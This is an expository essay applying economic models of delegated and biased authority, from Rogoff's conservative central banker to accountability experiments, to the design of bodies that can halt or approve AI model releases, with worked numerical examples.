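*G* is how far above normal society would like output to be, and *a* is the weight it puts on inflation. A banker with the same *G* and *a* produces average inflation of *bG*/*a*. Society would be better off if this banker promised zero average inflation and kept the promise, but the banker would break it once workers believed it.

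Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a banker whose weight on inflation, *A*, is larger than society's. Solving the two equations for that banker gives

*π* = *bG*/*A* − *bε*/(*A* + *b*²) and *y* = *y\** + *Aε*/(*A* + *b*²).

A larger *A* reduces average inflation and leaves average output unchanged. It also makes the banker less willing to let inflation rise to cushion a recession, so more of every shock reaches output. Judged by society's own values, the expected loss is

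*G*² + *ab*²*G*²/*A*² + *σ*²(*ab*² + *A*²)/(*A* + *b*²)²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the shocks. The middle term is the cost of average inflation, which falls as *A* rises. The last term is the cost of the shocks, which is lowest when the banker shares society's values.

A curve is flat at its lowest point. Moving *A* slightly above *a* therefore costs almost nothing in the last term but brings a real gain in the middle one, so a little bias is always worth having in this model. The best amount satisfies

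*A* − *a* = (*aG*²/*σ*²) × ((*A* + *b*²)/*A*)³.

The right side is always positive, so the best banker is more averse to inflation than society. As *A* grows, the right side shrinks toward *aG*²/*σ*² while the left side grows without limit, so the best weight is finite. Rogoff describes it as "large, but finite." The best bias is larger when the temptation *G* is strong and smaller when shocks are large.

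The following results are for *a* and *b* equal to 1, a temptation of 2 percent of output, and shocks with a standard deviation of 2 percent.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2.0% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 3.24 (the best) | 0.6% | 76% | 6.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 8.0 |

Even a fanatic does better here than a banker who shares society's values. But if shocks are typically twice as large, the best weight drops to about 1.9, and the fanatic produces a loss of 20, compared with 16 for the unbiased banker. Whoever picks the banker has to guess how large future shocks will be, and a wrong guess can make a helpful bias harmful.

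Few central banks were meaningfully independent in 1985, but independence has since become normal, according to Rogoff's *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021). Inflation fell over the same decades, and Rogoff gives independence most of the credit. The evidence on how independence affects output is more mixed. In the 1990s, Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* found that countries with more independent central banks had lost more output in recessions. In the disinflations of the early 1980s, Germany lost 3.6 percent of a year's output for each point by which inflation fell, while the United States lost 1.8 percent. Germany's central bank was famous for its toughness, so standard theory predicted that workers would believe it and that its disinflations would reduce output only slightly. Debelle and Fischer had no satisfactory explanation for Germany's larger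 loss. They also found no sign that independence made growth slower or less stable overall. Countries differ in many other ways, so the figures are at most a hint that Rogoff's tradeoff exists.

The economist Robert Hall, in a comment printed with Debelle and Fischer's paper, compared the problem to criminal sentencing. By the time a judge passes sentence, punishment can no longer deter the crime, so a judge who looks only at the case at hand will be too lenient. One answer is to appoint tough judges, but Hall thought that a bad idea "because they might convict the innocent."

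### Whose temptation it is

AI developers face a temptation of this kind if they publish rules about when they will hold a model back. A company may sincerely promise to delay any model that fails a safety test. But once it has spent the money and finished the model, and a rival is close behind, the company may find reasons to relax the rule.

If only the developer is tempted, giving the decision to an unbiased recipient is enough. Rogoff's argument for a biased recipient applies only when even a recipient with society's values would give in, and when other people expect this and act on it beforehand.

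That could happen with safeguards that a developer must build in from the start, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. In the earlier example, the release is worth 60 to the developer and 40 to users, and its expected harm is 80, of which the developer bears a tenth. The safeguard, which can't be added after training, costs the developer 30 and cuts the expected harm to 20.

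An unbiased safety body would release a finished model without the safeguard, because its benefits of 100 exceed its harm of 80. The developer expects this and skips the safeguard, since it makes 52 without it and 28 with it, and society gains 20. If the body counted harm double, it would stop the unprotected model but release the protected one, so the developer would build the safeguard and society would gain 50. If the body counted harm six times over, it would stop both, so the developer would build nothing and society would gain nothing. Any weight on harm between 1.25 and 5 leads the developer to build the safeguard, so here too the best bias is finite.

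A model that no safeguard can improve plays the role of Rogoff's shocks. If its benefits are 100 and its harm is 80, it should go ahead, but the body that counts harm double will stop it and lose the net benefit of 20. That body is still the better choice if fewer than 60 percent of models are of this kind.

A fixed rule might achieve the same result without a biased recipient. For example, the body could announce that it will never approve a model trained on unfiltered data. Debelle and Fischer note that the original theory of the inflation problem was an argument for such a rule, which would need only technicians to apply it. Rogoff's banker is useful because responding to shocks requires judgment. Similarly, the case for a biased recipient over a biased rule in AI is strongest where nobody can say in advance which safeguards a model will need.

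Rogoff recalls that the referees of the 1985 paper raised another objection. They regarded an independent central bank as a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. Rogoff replies that an institution creates friction, which may be enough. The amount of friction matters for a committee inside an AI company. If the company can replace the members after their first unwelcome decision, outsiders should expect roughly the decisions the company itself would have made.

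### An override that costs something

A central banker chosen for ordinary years will respond badly to an extreme shock. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) addresses this by letting the government dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. The loss deters the government from interfering in ordinary years, but when a shock is extreme, the threat of dismissal forces the banker to accommodate it.

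Once workers have signed their contracts, an inflation rate that differs from the government's preferred one by *d* points adds (*a* + *b*²)*d*² to society's loss, or 2*d*² with the numbers above. If an override adds 8 to the government's own loss, the government gains from it only when the gap exceeds 2 points. After a shock that would cut output by 8 percent, the best of Rogoff's bankers would choose inflation of about 2.5 percent, while the government would by then prefer 5.3. To avoid an override, the banker chooses 3.3. After any recessionary shock smaller than about 5 percent, he can choose the rate he prefers without being overridden.

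The override works only if its cost is neither too low nor too high. If overriding cost less than about 1, the government would want to do it even in a year without a shock, and the old temptation would return. If it cost a great deal, the banker would never give way. At a cost between these extremes, the government in this model never has to use its power, because the banker always yields just enough to avoid an override. An override that has gone unused for twenty years may therefore still be affecting policy.

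Lohmann's strong results assume that the government can precisely choose both the banker's values and the cost of an override, and that the public believes the government will intervene in a crisis and only in a crisis. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can meet these conditions in practice. Real override clauses are vague. The British Treasury, for example, may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", which an opportunistic government could claim to see whenever it wanted to intervene. Rogoff makes the opposite complaint about 2008, that central banks were too slow to activate an escape clause and deepened the recession.

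In Mihov and Sibert's alternative, which needs no government override, two policymakers serve overlapping terms. Some candidates are hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, and others are doves, who share society's values. At first, nobody can tell which is which. If the two votes differ, the committee compromises on about 29 percent of the inflation that the dove wants. A new dove has a reason to vote like a hawk, because a reputation for toughness lowers expected inflation and makes a later surprise less harmful. But when a large shock arrives, that reputation may be worth less than responding to the shock, so the dove votes for inflation. The committee is therefore tough on inflation in ordinary times but can still respond to extreme shocks. For a wide range of assumptions about the shocks and the share of hawks, it does better than either a zero-inflation rule or a single dove.

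A power to override an AI safety body might let a government release a halted model urgently needed against an epidemic. It raises the same two design problems. First, if a company's directors can overrule their safety committee by a simple vote in private, overruling is so easy that the committee's bias has very little effect. Requiring a public explanation, a waiting period or the consent of an outside body would make it harder. Second, the definition of an emergency is open to abuse, since a developer can nearly always point to a rival about to release something similar.

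A central bank that allows too much inflation this year can be stricter next year, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, can't take back the copies. An override that permits such a release should therefore be harder to use than one that imposes a halt.

### Changing the banker's pay instead of the banker

Rogoff's banker handles shocks worse than society would like. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, argues that society can avoid this by appointing a banker who shares its values and tying the banker's rewards to inflation.

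In the model above, the temptation to inflate is the same every year, so a constant penalty of 2*bG* for each point of inflation, or 4 in the example, cancels it exactly and average inflation falls to zero. The penalty doesn't change how the banker responds to shocks, because each point of inflation carries the same penalty whatever the shock. If Walsh is right, a good contract works better than appointing a biased banker. In the example, society's expected loss is 6.0 with the penalty, compared with 6.9 under the best biased banker.

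Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, shows that a government can get the same effect as the pay by setting the official target below the inflation rate it really wants. In the example, a banker with society's values and a target of −2 percent would deliver zero inflation on average and respond to shocks correctly. *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty* finds that Walsh's contract does better than Svensson's target when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, because the uncertainty makes inflation vary more under a target.

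*Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* identifies New Zealand's system as the one that most resembles a performance contract. Mihov and Sibert say that other examples of Walsh's contracts are hard to find. They cite an objection from other economists that may explain why, which is that somebody has to enforce the penalty. The government is tempted by surprise inflation too, so it has little reason to punish a banker who supplies it, and the contract only moves the credibility problem from the banker to the government.

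Herrendorf and Lockwood defend the biased person differently in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*. They assume that workers learn something about the coming shock before they sign their contracts. The temptation to inflate then varies from year to year, and a constant penalty removes only the average temptation.

The equations above can show why bias helps if the shock is split into a part *v* that workers know in advance and a part that surprises everyone. With Walsh's penalty in place, expected inflation is −*bv*/*A*, so it varies with *v*. Workers anticipate this variation, so it does nothing for output, and a larger *A* reduces it. The best extra weight follows the same formula as before, with the variance of *v* in place of *G*². If *v* has a standard deviation of 1 and the surprise part a standard deviation of 2, the best banker puts about 1.9 times society's weight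 on inflation, even with the penalty. The government would not need the bias if it could write a different penalty for every possible *v*, so Herrendorf and Lockwood's result holds only where it can't.

The AI equivalent of Walsh's contract would leave the decision with the developer and penalize it for harm through fines, legal liability or cuts to executives' bonuses. Herrendorf and Lockwood's reply applies well here, because the temptation to release early probably varies. It grows when a rival is close or when the company needs to raise money, and a fine that is right on average will be too small at those times.

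A simpler difficulty may matter more, which is that harm from AI is hard to tie to bonuses or fines. Statisticians measure inflation every month, so a central banker's pay can follow it closely. Serious harm from an AI model might be rare, appear years after the release and exceed everything the developer owns. A bonus would have little to be based on before the harm appeared, and the developer couldn't pay a large enough fine afterward. This favors giving control to a party that can block a release in advance.

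A biased recipient need not have an unusual temperament. Debelle and Fischer compared 17 industrial countries and found that low inflation was associated with a legal duty to pursue monetary stability and with the central bank's control over its own instruments. They found no significant link with the procedures for appointing its leaders. The sample is small and the estimates are imprecise, but the result suggests that writing the bias into a safety body's mandate might work at least as well as appointing pessimists. A mandate is also easier to revise. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* reconsiders Rogoff's and Walsh's results for central banks that face a risk of deflation as well as inflation, and a banker chosen for an aversion to inflation is no help against deflation.

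### Choosing between two biased agencies

Sometimes every party that could take control is biased. *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?* (Repullo, 1999) considers a bank that suddenly needs cash and two public agencies that could lend to it, a central bank and a deposit insurer. As in Aghion and Bolton's model, no court can check how sound the bank is, but the law can assign the lending decision according to how much cash the bank needs. Repullo concludes that the central bank should decide when the shortfall is small and the deposit insurer when it is large.

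In a simplified example, a bank owes insured depositors 100. If nobody lends to it, it closes and its assets fetch 60. If it gets a loan, it will end up worth either 130 or nothing. A failure now or later costs society another 20, and the agency in charge bears the full 20 as blame. Lending is right when the bank's chance of recovery is above 40 percent.

| Lowest chance of recovery at which the agency lends | Shortfall of 15 | Shortfall of 40 |
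|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 43% | 67% |
| Deposit insurer | 50% | 50% |

The central bank can lose only what it lends, so it becomes stricter as the loan grows. The deposit insurer has to repay all the depositors if the bank fails, however much of that money it has already lent, so its cutoff stays the same. The insurer is too strict in both cases because it ignores the 30 that shareholders would gain from a recovery. With a small enough loan, the central bank in this example would be too lenient.

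The law gives each decision to the agency that distorts it less. Neither agency is useful because of its bias, whereas Rogoff's banker is. For AI, a similar division might leave short delays to a company's own committee and give a public authority the power to forbid a release. The division is weakest at the boundary, because a banker who prefers the central bank has a reason to make a shortfall of 25 look like 15. A developer would have a similar reason to describe a grave test result as moderate.

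### Cheap halts and impatient rivals

In all these arguments, the benefits of the bias outweigh the needless stops it causes, so the arguments are stronger when those stops waste less. In the safeguard example, the body that counted harm double wasted 20 whenever it stopped a model that no safeguard could improve. If each halt were a short delay that wasted only 2, that body would be the better choice even if more than 90 percent of models were of that kind.

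However, the threat of a halt that does the developer little harm won't make it work harder. To discipline the developer best, a halt should harm it a lot and society very little. Competition can make this possible. If a rival offers a similar and safer model, users lose almost nothing while the halted developer loses them as customers.

If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the halt leaves users and victims roughly where they would have been and mainly moves the profit from one company to another. The threat may still encourage the first developer to build safeguards, but only if it can afford them. In the example, the safeguard left the developer with 28 instead of 52. If building it also took six months and the rival won the customers in the meantime, the developer could lose the 28 too. It might then give up, or move its work beyond the recipient's reach.

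Rogoff's central banker controls the only issuer of the national currency, whereas a safety committee inside one AI company has authority over only one of several competitors. The committee's bias toward safety can still improve that company's models, but it can keep a dangerous kind of model from reaching the public only if rivals are subject to a similar body or hold back for their own reasons.

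## Models of a decision-maker who knows less than the party it replaces

Suppose releasing an AI model gives society a payoff of 1 if the model is safe and −9 if it is unsafe, and 20 percent of models are unsafe. A safety body that shares society's values but cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones must treat them all alike. Releasing them all would give an average payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the body stops them all for a payoff of 0, including the 80 percent that are safe.

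Suppose the body now has a test that flags 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 74 pass, of which 2 are unsafe. Releasing those 74 yields 72 − 18 = 54, or 0.54 per model tested. The body now stops about a quarter of the models instead of all of them, although its values have not changed.

A body that gives harm three times its proper weight makes the same decisions. It counts the 2 unsafe models as a loss of 54 instead of 18, which is still less than the gain of 72. At five times the proper weight, it counts them as a loss of 90 and again stops every model. The table shows society's average gain per model for tests of different quality, all of which wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models. A zero means the body stops every model.

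| Share of unsafe models the test catches | Body weighs harm correctly | Three times too heavily | Five times too heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the top two rows, a decision-maker who knows too little looks like a cautious one, and in the bottom row even a large bias does no harm. The bias matters only in between, where the evidence is good enough to persuade a sensible person but not a very cautious one.

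This example assumes that the test is available without effort or expense. In practice, someone has to produce the evidence, and they may have reasons to hide it or not to look for it.

### Evidence from both sides

In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, the superior and the subordinate each choose how much effort to put into investigating, and each learns either everything about the possible projects or nothing. A superior who learns nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, but only because the model assumes that the subordinate's favorite project never harms the superior. That assumption is reasonable for a division manager choosing between two sensible investments, but not for a developer that wants to release an AI model that may be unsafe.

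A footnote in the paper considers a case closer to AI, in which one of the projects would hurt the superior, and her subordinate can prove which one. Even if she knows nothing about the projects, she can use her formal authority by refusing to approve a proposal until he proves that it is not the harmful one. A safety body with no laboratory could do the same with a developer. However, the model assumes that she can check his proof instantly and without effort, whereas checking a developer's evaluations takes time and skill.

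A superior who learns more can also end up worse off. Suppose she gains 100 from her best project and 80 from her subordinate's favorite. If she never investigates, he works hard and always finds his favorite, so she gets 80. If she learns the facts half the time, he expects to be overruled half the time, so he works less and finds his favorite only half the time. She then gets 100 in half of all cases, 80 in a quarter and nothing in the rest, for an average of 70, even if investigating takes her no effort.

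Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. Safety oversight involves both. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is monitoring. But if a safety body often replaces the developer's safeguards with its own, the developer's staff may put less effort into inventing safeguards.

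Formal authority also affects what the subordinate reveals. Suppose he has early findings that would help his superior investigate. Her favorite project is worth 30 percent as much to him as his own, and he has a 60 percent chance of finding his own. If she can overrule him, he keeps the findings to himself, because he is more likely to get his way while she is uninformed. If the decision were his, he would share them, since she could help him when he found nothing but could not overrule him when he found his project. A trigger that takes control from an incumbent with very different aims may therefore lead the incumbent to share less just when the recipient needs the information. This is a reason to impose a duty of disclosure well before the trigger.

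Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve it. A committee that first hears about an AI model a week before its launch would be in much the same position.

### Leaving the decision with the informed side

If the incumbent will not share what it knows, the recipient could let the incumbent decide. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) recounts that Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this can work better than asking for advice. In Dessein's model, only the incumbent has evidence, it cannot prove what it knows, and the decision is how much of something to do.

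Suppose the right delay for an AI model is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 weeks. Only the developer knows the right delay, but it always wants one week less. The loss from a decision is the square of its error in weeks. If the developer decides, the error is always one week, so the loss is 1.

If a safety body decides on the developer's advice, it cannot trust a stated figure, because the developer would understate it. The developer can credibly convey only whether the right delay is above or below 17 weeks. The body then chooses 18.5 or 13.5 weeks, with an average loss of about 3.1. The missing information does more harm than the developer's bias would. But if the developer wanted a delay three weeks shorter than the right one, nothing it said would be credible, and leaving the decision to it would give a loss of 9. The body would do better to choose 15 weeks without any information,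 for a loss of 8.3.

Garfagnini and colleagues find that delegation loses its advantage when the only choice is to accept or reject. If the informed party's bias is small, the approver follows its recommendation, which gives the same result as handing over the decision. If the bias is large and the approver would reject without advice, the approver ignores the recommendation and rejects everything.

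To apply their model to the release example, suppose the developer sees a private test score and the body has no test. The developer bears the full loss of 9 if the model is unsafe but gets an extra gain if it is safe. The simplest pattern of scores in the paper gives the following results.

| Developer's extra gain from a safe release | Share of models it recommends for release | Body's average payoff if it follows the advice |
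|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 78% | −0.04 |

The body follows the developer's advice in the first three rows and blocks every release in the fourth. Once the developer's extra gain passes 2.6, the share of models released drops from nearly three-quarters to none, although the body's values and knowledge haven't changed. A developer above that limit would benefit if it could commit to recommending releases less freely, because the body would then follow its advice.

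According to Garfagnini and colleagues, an approver with its own evidence should keep the decision and take advice from the informed side. It accepts if its own results are very good, rejects if they are very bad, and follows the recommendation in between. This also works better than requiring both sides to vote for acceptance. Under a two-vote rule, the informed side's vote matters only when the approver has seen fairly good results, so the informed side votes yes on weaker evidence of its own. Requiring several bodies to consent to a release has this drawback, although it makes caution harder to negotiate away.

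The incumbent may also choose what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers an expert who can learn about his own ideal decision, the decision-maker's, or both. If the expert makes the decision, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on research into what is best for the expert, so in some cases the expert gathers information that is equally useful to both of them. A developer that has to convince someone else might therefore run different tests from one that decides alone.

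### Strict rights that the holder expects to waive

In *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants*, Gârleanu and Zwiebel (2003) ask why lenders get strict rights that they often give up later. Borrowers rarely do the reverse and accept new restrictions in return for payment. In this model, the borrower starts with better information, but the lender can pay to find out what the borrower knows.

The borrower may later want to expand the business, and by then both sides will know whether expanding is worthwhile overall. But expansion shifts money from the lender to the borrower, for example by making the loan riskier, and only the borrower knows how much. The borrower always wants to expand and the lender never does. If the party with the right to decide would make the wrong choice, the two must bargain. Bargaining costs 5, including the lender's cost of finding out the amount at stake.

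Suppose expansion has an 80 percent chance of being worthwhile. If both sides knew the amount from the start, the borrower would keep the decision, because the two would then have to bargain only 20 percent of the time.

The lender may instead know only that the amount a borrower could shift is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If every borrower kept the decision, the lender would charge each of them for the average, 10. A borrower who could shift only 2 would then pay 8 too much. Giving the lender a veto would raise that borrower's expected bargaining costs by only 3, so he grants it. This raises the average among the remaining borrowers, and more of them grant a veto, until only those who could shift more than 14 keep the decision. The other 70 percent give the lender a veto, which it will waive four times out of five.

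The lender gets the veto because it knew less than the borrower when they signed the contract, not because it is good at judging expansions or because most expansions are bad. A contract that often gives the lender a veto may be working as the parties intended even if the lender rarely blocks an expansion.

A strict threshold for AI models could work similarly. A safety body would need to investigate only the models that crossed the threshold, and it would let most of them through after a closer look. But it would have to learn quickly once a model crossed. Otherwise, it would have to choose between keeping a stop that might be needless and waiving it without enough information. In return for a waiver, it should ask for evidence or better safeguards rather than money.

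Dessein (2004), in *Information and Control in Ventures & Alliances*, offers another reason for giving control to the less informed side. After the deal, both sides can see new evidence from the project itself. An entrepreneur who privately knows that his project is good has less to fear from letting an investor intervene than one who knows that his is bad, because the evidence will probably be favorable. Giving up control is therefore a way to signal confidence in the project.

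This signal can make the investor less likely to use the control she receives. Suppose she gets 100 if the project succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 40 for certain if she restructures it. She restructures if she puts the chance of success below 40 percent. She then receives bad news that is three times as common in failing projects as in successful ones. If she had put the chance of success at 60 percent, she lowers her estimate to 33 percent and restructures. If the entrepreneur's offer of control had persuaded her that the chance was 80 percent, she lowers her estimate only to 57 percent and lets him continue, so he has gained real authority by giving up formal authority.

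Dessein cites evidence that fits this theory. Venture capitalists tend to get more control where they face more uncertainty, and in a study of 200 biotechnology alliances by Josh Lerner and Robert Merges, the research firm had less control when the project was at an early stage. An AI developer that volunteers for strict oversight might likewise earn some trust, but the offer is informative only if a developer with something to hide would be afraid to make it. Such a developer could offer control without risk if the overseer never sees bad news, or if the developer can easily take that control back.

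### Whether a biased decision-maker learns more

In the release example, the test was free. If the body has to pay for it, a bias toward stopping reduces its reason to do so. The unbiased body gains 0.54 from the test. A body that gives harm three times its proper weight gains only 0.18 by its own reckoning, because it considers stopping everything nearly as good. At five times the proper weight, the gain is zero. If the test cost 0.3, only the unbiased body would buy it, and society would be 0.24 better off. The moderate bias, which did no harm when the test was free, would now lead the body to decide without testing.

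In other models, bias can make people investigate more. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast 2007) argues that public officials should be biased, sometimes for the people they deal with and sometimes against them. In the 2004 draft, the official supplies most of the evidence. A supervisor can make him reveal everything he finds but cannot see how hard he looked, so his bias affects his effort without distorting his report.

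Suppose a tax official decides whom to investigate. An innocent taxpayer loses 1 if investigated, a guilty one gains 5 by escaping investigation, and half of all taxpayers are guilty. A careful official is right 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. Averaged over all taxpayers, care reduces the losses of the innocent by 0.15 and the gains of the guilty by 0.75. An official who sympathizes with taxpayers therefore has a reason to be careless, while a hostile one has a reason to be careful. Heart patients, by contrast, want surgery only if they need it, so a doctor who cares about them will want to get the diagnosis right.

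A developer that would profit from an unsafe model and escape most of the blame resembles the guilty taxpayer, so a somewhat hostile examiner may investigate more thoroughly. One that would itself suffer badly from an accident is more like the patient.

Complaints give another reason for hostility. People complain about officials' mistakes that hurt them but not about those that help them, so a supervisor who relies on complaints will mostly correct the first kind. A developer will likewise contest a needless stop, but it won't report that an examiner overlooked a danger.

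People with the right bias may be hard to recruit. If employers cannot observe that bias, the draft finds that the job can attract the most and least suitable people but not those in between. A safety body might end up with some examiners eager to catch dangerous models and others eager to approve them. Raising pay makes those already in the job work harder, but it also attracts people who care less about the work.

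Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, look at why an official would become an expert. Learning an agency's records, procedures and policy area takes years, and much of that knowledge is worth little in another job. Officials who don't care about policy ("slackers") never make the effort. Those who do care ("zealots") make it if they have secure jobs and enough discretion to move policy toward their own views. The legislature would prefer experts with no agenda, but in this model it cannot get them.

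A legislature might accept a zealot, here a biased expert, over a neutral clerk who knows less. Suppose events that the clerk cannot foresee push a policy's results away from the legislature's target, with an average squared error of 4. The expert foresees these events and can offset them, but he aims for a result 1 away from the target, so the average squared error is 1. The legislature does better with the expert as long as his goal is less than 2 away from its target.

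The argument applies only partly to AI safety. Many employers value general skill in machine learning, so the labor market already rewards people for acquiring it. Knowledge of one company's systems, or of a regulator's procedures, fits the model better. The model also does not imply that the zealot would favor caution, since an official devoted to faster innovation would have the same reason to become an expert.

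In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), an adviser investigates and a decision-maker chooses what to do. The adviser can hide what he finds but cannot falsify it. The two want the same outcome but disagree about the facts. This disagreement makes the adviser work harder, because he expects the evidence to prove him right.

Suppose a model's riskiness is measured on a scale where the decision-maker's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is 1. Each estimate has a variance of 1, and a successful investigation produces a reading whose error also has a variance of 1. The loss from a decision is its squared distance from the truth. If the adviser reveals whatever he finds, he expects a successful investigation to reduce the loss by 1.25. An adviser who shared the decision-maker's best guess would expect a reduction of only 0.5.

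The pessimistic adviser will hide some findings. If the decision-maker took his silence to mean that he had found nothing, he would conceal mildly reassuring results. A decision-maker who understands this will suspect that silence hides good news, and will lower her estimate of the risk when he reports nothing. The adviser then has another reason to investigate, because he needs findings to show her. Che and Kartik find that a small difference of opinion is worth having, because the adviser works noticeably harder and hides very little.

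The same is not generally true of a small difference in values. An adviser who differs from the decision-maker only in disliking harm more has no reason to expect that the evidence will, on average, move the decision-maker toward the decision he prefers. By this argument, an adviser with slightly different beliefs is more useful than one with slightly different values.

But the benefit largely disappears if the adviser makes the decision himself, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. In the example, his expected saving falls from 1.25 back to 0.5. Aghion and Tirole found that giving a subordinate authority makes him investigate more, because nobody can overrule him, but here it can make him investigate less. If a trigger gives a pessimist release authority, the developer has to do the persuading. The pessimist may therefore be more useful as an investigator who has to convince others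 than as the holder of that authority.

### When the applicant does the research

*Research and the Approval Process*, a 2019 paper by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, studies an approver who depends on the applicant's own research, as drug regulators depend largely on companies' trials. The applicant pays for the research and decides whether to continue it. Henry and Ottaviani compare several ways of dividing authority between the applicant and the approver and conclude that giving the applicant more authority is best for society when research is costly enough.

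The release example shows how a cautious approver can obtain better evidence, and how the cost of research limits this. Suppose the developer earns 1 from any release, bears none of the harm and pays for the testing. The test that catches 90 percent of unsafe models costs 0.1 per model, and a more thorough one that catches 98 percent costs 0.2. An approver with society's values would accept the cheaper test, so the developer would use it, and society would gain 0.44 after subtracting the cost of the test. An approver that weighed harm five times too heavily would reject every model if it had only the cheaper test's results, but would accept models that passed the thorough test. The developer would still make money with the thorough test, so it would pay for it, and society would gain 0.48.

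The same bias made the test useless when the body had to take the evidence as it was, but it helps here because the developer can respond by producing more evidence. If the thorough test cost 0.8, however, the developer would give up because running it would lose money, and society would lose the 0.44 that a less demanding approver would have secured. The approver may not know what better evidence would cost, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

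An approver that relies on the applicant for evidence also lets the applicant choose what to report. The approver can respond by treating a missing result as a bad one, much as Che and Kartik's decision-maker draws conclusions from silence. To do that, it has to know which tests the applicant could have run, so even an approver that does no research needs some expertise.

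## Laboratory experiments on deciding for others and on holding authority

A modeler decides how cautious the recipient is, but an experiment can look for what makes real people cautious by giving them similar facts and changing their situation. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people how acceptable a drug was for the American market. They examined how the answers depended on the drug's expected benefits and side effects, whether it was already on sale, and whether people felt accountable for their decision.

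People were more willing to accept a drug with larger benefits or smaller risks. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. If the risk of such a drug was moderate or high, accountable people were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so laziness does not explain why they avoided the decision.

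Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to a dislike of losses and a fear of blame, which reinforce each other when a change would harm identifiable people. Suppose a drug would save 90 patients and kill 10, and an official gets ten times as much blame for a death she causes as for one she fails to prevent. Approving the drug then brings her 100 units of blame and refusing it brings 90, so she refuses. If the drug is already on sale, withdrawing it would cause the 90 deaths, so she leaves it on sale. She knows the facts in both cases, so any fault is a bias of values.

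On this account, accountability leads people to preserve the status quo, which does not always mean stopping something. Before an AI model's release, the status quo is holding it back. Once millions of people rely on the model, withdrawing it is the change that harms people, as is closing a firm with thousands of employees. If the drug result carries over, a committee that fears blame will block more releases needlessly and will more often fail to withdraw models that should be withdrawn.

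The delays also matter for trigger design. If the recipient never decides, it has in effect stopped the project, and if it passes the decision back to the incumbent, it has undone the transfer. A contract can reduce both problems by stating what happens if the recipient has not decided by a certain date.

Tetlock and Boettger are reluctant to call the pattern irrational. Someone who believes causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a principled reason to refuse the drug.

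### What accountability does to judgment

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a theory that accountable people who know their audience's views, and have no earlier position to defend, simply move toward those views, while people who have already committed themselves defend what they did. This is an argument for moving control to a newcomer, who has no record to defend, unlike the incumbent. The advantage may not last, since a newcomer that approves one doubtful release then has a record of its own. Greater accountability could also make a new committee less cautious if it reports to executives who want a launch.

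Accountability can make people worse at reading evidence. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had people make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with other details, some of them irrelevant. The irrelevant details weakened accountable people's predictions more than other people's. A developer could exploit this by burying one alarming test result in a long file of harmless ones. An accountable reader who gave every page some weight would be less cautious and less able to tell dangerous models from sound ones.

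Subjects in *Accountability* gave irrelevant details too much weight, but in *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, accountable people who received uninformative market research relied more on their own judgment. Being accountable led research and account staff to give research more weight and creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A safety committee of engineers and lawyers might also split by profession, and its members' confidence would be weak evidence that they were right.

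### Outsiders are not cautious by nature

Recipients usually decide on behalf of other people, but experiments suggest that this alone does not make them more careful. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) reviewed studies, some of which had found more risk-taking for others and some no such effect. The average difference was very small at most.

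The average combines results that differ by type of decision. In medical decisions, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves, which can lead them to choose either more treatment or less. They are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else than for themselves if it prevents a deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death. A committee might similarly hold back an AI model it considers dangerous but rush the release of one it considers protective, such as a model that finds software flaws before criminals do.

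One explanation for the differences is social values theory, which holds that people choose for others what their society admires, which is boldness in some matters and caution in others. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, applied the theory to physical safety, where it predicts that people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. If the theory is right, a recipient's caution depends partly on whether its members see a release as a safety decision or a business one.

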